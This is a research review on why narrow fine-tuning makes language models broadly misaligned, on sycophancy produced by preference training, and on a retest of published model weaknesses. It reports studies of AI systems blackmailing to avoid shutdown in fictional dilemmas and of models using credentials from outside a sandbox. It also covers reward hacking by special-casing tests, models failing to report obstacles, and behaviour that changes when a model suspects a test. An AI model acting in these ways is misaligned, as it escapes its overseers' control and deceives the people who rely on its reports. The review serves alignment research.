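Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming. Another model scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. As Drake and Eberstadt report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

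These rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6% instead of 20%.

The controls show that flawed code alone doesn't cause broad misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code for an educational purpose. The model seems to pick up on whether the person writing the code is betraying the user, as when someone slips insecure code into an ordinary program rather than writing it for a lesson the user wants. Developers can use the same idea as a remedy by adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt did this, the rate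 of misaligned answers in one model fell from 4.75% to zero.

Narrow training on subjects other than code can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on separate sets of wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, but the corresponding correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original model's first suggestion is freelance work, and the model trained on bad advice about cars first suggests robbing a bank.

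However, training on harmless but unusual material can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent responses after training on odd aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, about the same as other researchers had found with some harmful datasets. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from unusual training in general, so it is important to compare results with those from a matched harmless dataset.

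### Why models don't learn the exception

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained to give bad answers only about medicine with what a model learns by default. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

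Adding good advice on other subjects did not prevent broad misalignment, even when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent it, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the exception either.

They succeeded by penalising changes outside medicine:

total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + β × D

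D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's. The researchers calculated it on sample answers about other subjects, such as finance. β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a harmless word a probability of 90% and a harmful one 10%. If fine-tuning reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. If it only shifts them to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04, and if it doesn't change them, the divergence is zero.

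With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A weaker penalty sometimes seemed to work just as well, but the model gave misaligned answers when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. It had still learned the general pattern, but too weakly to affect its answers before the scaling.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the efficiency of the narrow and general solutions. They multiplied each solution's final weight change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each size. The narrow solution usually needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's. Efficiency here means much the same as it does in the explanation of grokking.

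To measure stability, they mixed noise into the weight change:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

Here x is the original change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. If y is as large as x, the noise alters the direction of the change but not its size. With ε = 0.6, for example, the new change contains 80% of x. At any noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

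The researchers also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty, and continued training them on the medical examples. The models became broadly misaligned, so training on bad medical advice alone was enough to move them from the exception to the general pattern.

The general solution has a lower loss even on medical examples, which is surprising because both solutions give bad advice there. One possible reason is that the narrow solution has to recognise a medical question first, and even rare failures to do so raise the average loss a lot. Suppose a narrow model gives the next word of the bad advice a probability of 70% in 95 cases out of 100, but only 1% in the five cases where it fails to recognise the subject. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.36 + 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.57. A general model that always gives the word 60% has a lower loss, 0.51, even though it gives the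 word a lower probability on average. This is still a hypothesis, and its weak point is that language models are usually very good at recognising medical questions.

### Room and time for an exception

If models behave badly everywhere because an exception is hard to learn, they should do so less when fine-tuning has more capacity to learn one. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the insecure code. Developers often freeze a model's original weights and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change in weights can take. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the original weights and has no such limit.

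With an adapter of rank 1, 10.4% of answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In four more pairs of runs, the rate averaged 3.4% with rank 32 and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. This fits the comparison with verbs, because a network with enough capacity can store an exception without changing the rule.

This evidence is limited because the researchers trained only one model at each rank. The higher-rank adapters also learned the training examples more thoroughly, so rank may not be the only cause. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the rate of misaligned answers was about 2% or less at every rank. Capacity also made little difference with bad medical advice, which produced 25% misaligned answers with a rank-32 adapter and 22% with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice is closer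 to general misconduct than insecure code is, so learning it leads to broad misalignment even when the model has the capacity to learn an exception.

The number of different examples also matters. Soligo and colleagues found that a model could learn bad medical advice narrowly, without any penalty, when trained repeatedly on very few examples. The limit was about four examples for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for rank 32. With so few, the model may memorise them, much as young children use "came" and "went" correctly before they know many regular verbs. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

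A model can also learn in an order that resembles the children's. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models at intervals during training on insecure code. In the runs that ended in broad misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in five of seven such runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Early stopping did not work for models trained on reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier.

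### Broad but uneven

A broadly misaligned model can behave much worse on some questions than on others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores ranging from about 73 on some questions to 99 on others, on a scale where 100 is harmless. The researchers predicted these scores from the original model's internal activity while it processed each question, before any harmful training, and the predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

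Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, hoping one would lead to a narrower solution. None produced clearly better behavior at the same or a lower training loss. This fits the finding that models reach the general solution unless something actively prevents it, although the researchers tried only a few kinds of schedule.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the unevenness to how similar a prompt is to the training data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured each one's distance from the average training prompt, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to answer closer prompts more harmfully, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations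 of model and dataset.

Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average when the researchers presented the same content as code instead of advice. Training on bad advice may affect a model's behavior more broadly because most user questions look more like requests for advice than like code.

The spread of misconduct therefore looks more like analogy than like a rule that applies equally to every case. Bad examples have more effect on prompts that the model already represents in a similar way, just as, in Plaut and colleagues' formula, a training word has more effect on words whose spellings overlap with its own.

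### A bad character the model already knows

The comparison with verbs explains why an exception in conduct is hard to learn, but not why insecure code, bad medical advice and bank robbery belong to the same pattern. A child hears -ed on many different verbs, so the pattern is in the data. Six thousand programming answers contain nothing about robbing banks, so the model must already have connected these behaviors in pretraining.

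Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that a persona, or type of character, connects the narrow training to the broad misalignment. Pretraining text contains many people and fictional characters who behave badly in one way and also in others. Representing what kind of character is speaking helps a model predict what they will say next. Fine-tuning on bad examples may strengthen a character that the model already represents.

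The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They tested the 1,000 most promising features by adding them to the model's activity. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, had an especially strong effect. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain.

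Another experiment suggests that the model already has such a category. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, without showing it examples of them. The model still became broadly misaligned, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

Broad misalignment could also come from losing earlier safety training, which would be interference in the sense used for verbs. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) showed that removing a model's refusals on one subject can reduce them on others, and that training on a small set of examples from the affected subjects largely restores the refusals. But lost safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o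 that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Two later studies suggest that there is more than one kind of "bad character". Drake and Eberstadt extracted a direction for misaligned behaviour from models trained on each of four harmful datasets. After correcting for similarities shared by all activity in the model, they found that the directions for code and medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, where 1 means identical. The other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. When Li and colleagues removed the direction for insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

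Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they had told to be evil. Harmfulness in the models told to be evil showed no consistent relation to distance from the training data. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the model to a generally evil persona. The result is good evidence against a complete switch, but a persona could still contribute if some prompts bring it out more than others. The interventions on GPT-4o are hard to explain without some shared representation of misconduct.

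### Does the effect grow with model size?

The comparison with verbs doesn't clearly predict how model size affects broad misalignment. Larger models can store more exceptions, which should make narrow learning easier. But they may also have learned more about what bad characters are like, which should make misconduct spread more readily.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect grew with model size. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. The correlation between size and the increase in misalignment was 0.67. Among the open models, only the chat models from the two largest families, Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, showed a significant effect in both training runs. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models tested became misaligned, and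 the correlation with size was 0.90. However, the code result depends mainly on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

Among smaller models, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relation between size and susceptibility after testing eight models on 13 datasets. Its susceptibility score was 0.236 for Qwen3-8B and 0.197 for Qwen3-32B. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 had nearly the same score as each other. An earlier study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite found that the larger Qwen3 model was more susceptible with medical data, giving about 42% misaligned answers compared with at most 9% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

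A model's generation may affect its resistance to broad misalignment more than its size does. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, although Qwen3.8-27B's fine-tuning had worked normally. Both models are close in size to Qwen3-32B, so their resistance probably comes from their training rather than their size. The available results give no reason to expect that scale alone will remove the problem, and at the largest sizes tested, scale may make it worse.

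### Does good conduct spread too?

If narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, it might also make a model behave well in general. The easiest case is a model that has only recently become misaligned. OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, it no longer gave misaligned answers to the test questions. The secure code may mostly have restored what the model had learned before, so this is weak evidence that narrow training can produce good behavior in a model that hasn't already learned it.

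Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful but not safe. They trained copies of it, each on 500 ordinary examples and 500 good responses to requests from a single harmful category, either harassment or illegal acts. Each copy's good responses followed one of four written sets of principles, based on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to humans. All the copies became safer on a general test, including in categories removed from the training data. How far the improvement spread depended on the principles, and the set that worked best with broad training was not always the best with narrow training. Some of the improvement may have come from the copies simply learning to refuse, which is a suitable response to many kinds of harmful request.

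In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a wider range of conduct in a larger experiment. They gave two models the same training for 95% of the computation. For the remaining 5%, one continued standard training and the other was rewarded for good conduct, such as honesty and caution, in conversations about health. The second model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible programming tasks, its score improved from 14% to 40%.

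In a related experiment with conversations on many subjects, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good conduct. The improvement disappeared, so it had come from rewarding good conduct rather than from the subjects. The model trained for good conduct on many subjects refused more often, in 24% of responses on the safety tests compared with 13% for the comparison model. It still did better when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

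That training may also protect a model against later bad examples. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without this training. But the comparison model had not gone through the reinforcement learning stage, so any long reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

Training a model on examples of good behavior doesn't always generalize well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A model that already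 behaves well in most of these scenarios may learn little from more examples of the right choice, but an explanation can apply to other situations.

The best dataset consisted of conversations in which users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the model gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The conversations also improved the model's behaviour more than the scenarios did on a separate, broader assessment. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, in which models first trained on explanations of their intended values followed those values better in unfamiliar situations.

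The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to follow the company's written principles more closely. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. Rewriting can change both the advice and the reasons for it, so this comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed on their own.

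## Sycophancy, and a retest of published weaknesses

Since 2022, researchers have described many weaknesses in language models, from miscounting letters to flattering users. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the original tests behind 50 widely cited findings of this kind, using 20 newer models. Their study is the most direct evidence available on which errors disappear as models improve, although it compares models by release date, not size.

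The models came from eight developers, which released them between July 2024 and September 2026. Some were small and some large, and some were open and others closed. For each finding, Queen and Zou calculated

relative effect = effect in newer models / effect in the original study

A value of 1 means the weakness is as strong as in the original study, and 0 means it has gone. They fitted a trend line to the results by release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. If that value was 0.2 or less, they classified the finding as expired. For example, ChatGPT invented 55% of its references in one of the original studies. If the effect is that percentage, the finding expires once the trend line falls to 11%. An expired weakness can still be strong in individual models.

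On this measure, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The expired findings lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to Gubailovsky's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more", 2026). Models stopped reasoning for too long about simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the paper that described the problem. Models' stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

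### Sorting the weaknesses

Queen and Zou grouped the findings by research area. The table instead groups some of them by what a model needs to avoid the error, and includes all three that grew.

| What the model needs | Expired | Weakened | Grew stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule or procedure | Miscounting letters; errors in arithmetic in other bases; missing facts in the middle of long texts | Reversal curse; two-hop questions; losing track of instructions over several turns | None |
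| Particular facts | Inventing references | Inventing software package names; false statements in niche subjects | None |
| Something else | Giving up correct answers when challenged; leaking private details from meetings; preferring AI-written abstracts | Social biases; preferring longer answers when judging; jailbreaks; prompt injection | Preferring its own answers when judging; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven random numbers |

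The reversal curse is a model's difficulty in using a fact in the reverse of the direction it learned. A model that can name a museum's first director may be unable to name the museum when given the director. A two-hop question, such as where a film's director was born, requires two facts in sequence. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injection hides instructions in text the model has to process.

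The expired errors in the top row fit the prediction well. Counting letters and converting between number bases are procedures that work on any input, and newer models mostly carry them out correctly. The reversal curse and two-hop questions fit less well. Both require only a trivial rule, but the model has to apply it to facts stored in its parameters, and it may be unable to retrieve a fact when asked about it in the reverse direction. These errors therefore depend partly on how the model stored each fact, which could explain why they have only weakened.

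All three weaknesses that grew are in the bottom row. A model that gives its own answers higher marks doesn't lack a rule or a fact. Uneven random numbers are an odd case, because "choose every number equally often" is a very simple rule. But no single answer breaks it, so training that scores one answer at a time can't detect the unevenness.

The overall counts support the distinction less clearly. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, as had six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception, which is almost the same proportion. If only errors on rules disappeared quickly, the reasoning findings should have expired at a much higher rate than the others. Developers can also train against well-known weaknesses. Since Queen and Zou reused the original tests, some models may have seen the questions, and a model can learn how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" without learning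 to count letters.

### Invented references

The near disappearance of invented references seems to contradict the claim that errors on item-specific knowledge fall slowly. Walters and Wilder documented the problem in a 2023 study. They asked ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they rarely got an invented reference. Turner (2026) writes in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that the best current models invent almost no references or none, though some others still do.

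However, a model writing a literature review can keep to well-known works, so it can avoid inventing references without knowing the rare ones. It has less choice when asked about a niche subject, and false statements on such subjects have become less of a problem but have not disappeared. This matches Smith and colleagues' finding that even very large models give worse references on obscure topics.

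Invented references have also become a bigger problem in published research, although the newest models have stopped producing them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. These references were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers by small teams of early-career researchers. The papers predate the latest models in the retest, so the two results are compatible.

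Academic publishing also makes many weaknesses look more current than they are. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 days in 2026. Turner cites an April 2026 paper that tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question.

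### How training rewards agreement

Gubailovsky's headline about flattery is too broad. The finding that models give up a correct answer when the user objects, a well-known form of sycophancy, is among those that no longer hold. But another form grew, in which models praise something more if the user has said they like it. How training can produce sycophancy helps explain why one form declined and the other grew.

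In a common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score. It usually learns scores that fit this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. The reward model fits this by scoring the agreeing answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher.

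The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best trade-off changes the odds between the two answers as follows:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

If the model originally gave both answers equally often and β is 1, it now agrees 60% of the time, as the raters would. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model agrees 98% of the time, which greatly amplifies the raters' weak preference.

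Raters also value accuracy, which matters when the user is wrong. Suppose that accuracy and agreement contribute separately to the score, and that between two answers that differ only in accuracy, raters choose the accurate one 55% of the time. The preference for agreement is then stronger, so with β at 0.1, the model agrees with a mistaken user about 89% of the time. If raters instead choose the accurate answer 70% of the time, the model agrees only about 1% of the time. In both cases, the same training procedure amplifies whichever preference is stronger in the ratings.

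This may be why models improved at defending correct answers but not at giving honest praise. Developers can check a factual answer and reward the model for keeping to it under pressure. They have no answer key for how good a user's poem is, so training does less to counter the preference for agreement. This explanation fits the retest, but Queen and Zou did not test it by changing how a model was trained.

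Agreeing with the user is also an easy pattern to learn. It applies to poems, business plans and political opinions, and the user's message often shows which answer would please them. In this report's terms, it is regular knowledge with a high type frequency, so a better learner should learn it better. The distinction between rules and items can help predict how well a model will learn a pattern, but not whether its developers wanted it to.

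In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, including plainly harmful ones. According to Gubailovsky, the company acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate approval or disapproval in further training, so the model had learned to give answers that pleased people instead of helping them.

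### Sycophancy and model size

Early studies found that larger models were more sycophantic. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues used automatically generated tests in 2022 and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used three of these tests on Google's PaLM models, with questions from surveys of language researchers and philosophers and from a political quiz. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Training the models to follow instructions increased it at every size.

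The original PaLM models had not gone through that further training, so human ratings can't explain why the larger ones were more sycophantic. The 2023 study gives no clear reason. One possibility is that people's stated views are a good predictor of what they say next in ordinary text, and larger models learn this pattern more accurately. The questions also had no correct answers, so repeating the user's opinion did not make the model less accurate.

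Later tests pressured models to change their position and found the opposite. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), the user kept disagreeing with the model or pressing an unethical view for five turns. Larger models held their position longer and changed it less often. The reasoning model o3-mini lasted longest in debates, with an average of 4.97 turns out of five.

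The same study shows that training affects sycophancy even when model size is constant. When users pressed unethical views, Qwen-2.5 72B resisted for an average of 1.77 turns with pretraining alone and 1.32 turns after instruction tuning. Most other model families showed the same difference, but Gemma did not.

Larger models were also less sycophantic in *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which had small open models score images of fantasy characters. The larger models based their scores more closely on what the image showed. The correlation between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size was −0.96, but the published significance level corresponds to only six models.

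These results don't necessarily conflict with the early ones. Larger models are likely to be better at inferring a user's politics, which makes it easier to repeat them, and more confident of right answers, which makes it easier to resist false objections. Sycophancy may therefore rise with size on questions of opinion and fall on questions that have a correct answer.

### Sycophancy in newer models

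Sycophancy shows no steady trend across model generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, where higher is worse. The rise and fall are statistically reliable but small, and Gemini 3.0 does not differ significantly from Gemini 2.0.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers far more models, 102 from 17 companies, including those behind the main chat products of September 2026. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 count the considerations each model gave for and against what a person was already inclined to do. Newer models were no more one-sided than older ones. Measures of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either.

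This is hard to reconcile with Queen and Zou's finding about praise, unless the two studies measured different things. A model's general level of flattery can stay the same while its praise depends more on what the user seems to want. For example, it might praise a poem more warmly when the user is proud of it and criticise the same poem more harshly when the user dislikes it. An average over many conversations would hide that change. If newer models are better at detecting what users want, this form of sycophancy is likely to grow.

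Data from real use also suggest that sycophancy is more common in conversations where nobody can check the answer. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People may also press harder for support on these subjects, so the lack of a checkable answer is only one possible reason for the higher rates.

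But a definite rule does not always protect a model from pressure. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) had 22 models referee a tabletop role-playing game in which certain actions require a dice roll. The prompt told the models to act as referees, but the players described their actions in persuasive language that treated success as certain or deserved. On average, the models let the player skip a required roll in 9.26% of cases.

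Newer versions didn't always do better. The failure rate was 14.34% for GPT-5, 18.17% for GPT-5.4 and 7.18% for GPT-5.5. Among Claude models, it was 3.39% for Sonnet 4.5, 4.80% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.11% for Sonnet 5. The models applied the rule in the large majority of cases, so most of the failures probably came from the wording rather than ignorance of the rule. They resemble the failures on altered riddles in an earlier section, where a familiar framing made models fail a task they could do.

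### Reward hacking

Sycophancy is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was supposed to check. The measure is a person's approval in the case of sycophancy, and often a set of automatic tests in programming.

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests check three particular lists. The model can cheat by writing a program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers. This passes the tests just as well as a program that sorts any list. Each such program is a small table of memorised items, but the strategy of finding out what the tests check and satisfying only that works on thousands of different tasks. A model can learn this strategy as a rule and apply it to tests it has never seen, much as it can add -ed to a new verb.

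Whether training favours cheating depends on how often it passes the tests compared with honest work. If cheating passes 80% of the time, training strengthens it on a difficult task where honest attempts pass 30% of the time, but strengthens honest work on an easier task where honest attempts pass 95% of the time. A larger model can do more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating, but it is also better at finding flaws in the tests for the tasks it can't do. As with sycophancy, this gives no reason to expect size alone to determine whether training favours cheating.

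Researchers can measure cheating with programming tasks that have no honest solution. Jagadeesh and colleagues' training for good conduct in health conversations, described in the previous section, raised a model's score on such a test without changing the model's size. But the score was still only 40%, so the model had not fully learned to admit when it couldn't do a task.

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges. A judge that prefers its own answers rewards a style of writing as well as quality, and a model trained on its scores can learn that style. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more. This agrees with the retest, where a judge's preference for its own answers was one of the three weaknesses that grew.

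### Alignment scores between versions

A new version of a model can do better than the previous one on some alignment tests and worse on others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. The newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

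Anthropic reported a much larger change, according to a November 2026 Help Net Security article. The company ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model.

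Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the companies changed their models' training between versions. A model that leaves its sandbox to finish a task could usually have stayed inside it, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% more likely reflects a change in what training rewarded than an increase in size. Part of the fall may also occur only in tests. Suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

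## Errors that change from one attempt to the next

A model can complete a task on one attempt and fail at it on another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports results for Agent S3, a program that operates a computer, running on GPT-5. In ten attempts at each task, it completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. It always failed on about 22% and had mixed results on the remaining 42%. A missing rule or fact could explain the tasks it always failed, but can't easily explain the mixed results, because the agent completed each of those tasks at least once.

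### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide this kind of error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around their average. If the error is the squared distance from the correct answer, averaged over many attempts, then

error = bias² + variance

Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

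incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two models take a ten-question test many times and each gets 30% of the answers wrong. Model A always fails the same three questions, while Model B has a 30% chance of failing each question on each attempt. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the target for every question is 1.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, average over the test | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
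| Model B, every question | 0.3 | (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.7 |

Model B's incoherence equals its accuracy because of how answers are scored. A question that a model gets right with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. If Model B improved to 95% accuracy on every question, its variance would fall to about 0.05 but its incoherence would rise to 0.95. A model with high incoherence may therefore make very few errors.

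### The Hot Mess study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They treat bias as a sign of pursuing a wrong goal and variance as a sign of inconsistency.

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters attempted each task at least 30 times. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

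For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used log loss, the penalty that models minimise in pretraining, and split it into bias and variance. For software repairs, they used the squared error on each automatic test, as in the example above. Open-ended safety questions have no single correct answer, so they measured only how much the answers varied.

Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty could have caused this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, and found that longer attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

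*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result of the comparison within questions. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. If so, the result might reflect the questions more than the models.

In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with model size on easy MMLU questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, and the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but incoherence did not rise in Llama 3 on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

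The share of error due to variance rose most clearly with size in very small models, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each model then produced its own path, starting every step from where the last one had ended. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. However, the models always chose the most probable next digit, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points, not from repeating an attempt.

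### Do larger models vary more?

Log loss makes accurate models look especially incoherent, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out. When a model answers with a single letter, the average used in the log-loss calculation is almost entirely the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is practically zero and all the error counts as variance. Model B would therefore score about 1 instead of 0.7. Over a whole test, the measure is roughly

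incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's most common answer / wrong answers

Suppose that, out of ten questions, a small model always gives the same wrong answer to four and gets another four right 80% of the time. It averages 4.8 errors per run through the ten, of which 0.8 are on questions it sometimes gets right, so its incoherence is 0.8/4.8 = 0.17. A larger model is always wrong on only one question and gets the same four right 90% of the time, so its incoherence is 0.4/1.4 = 0.29. The larger model gets those four questions wrong half as often, yet its incoherence is higher.

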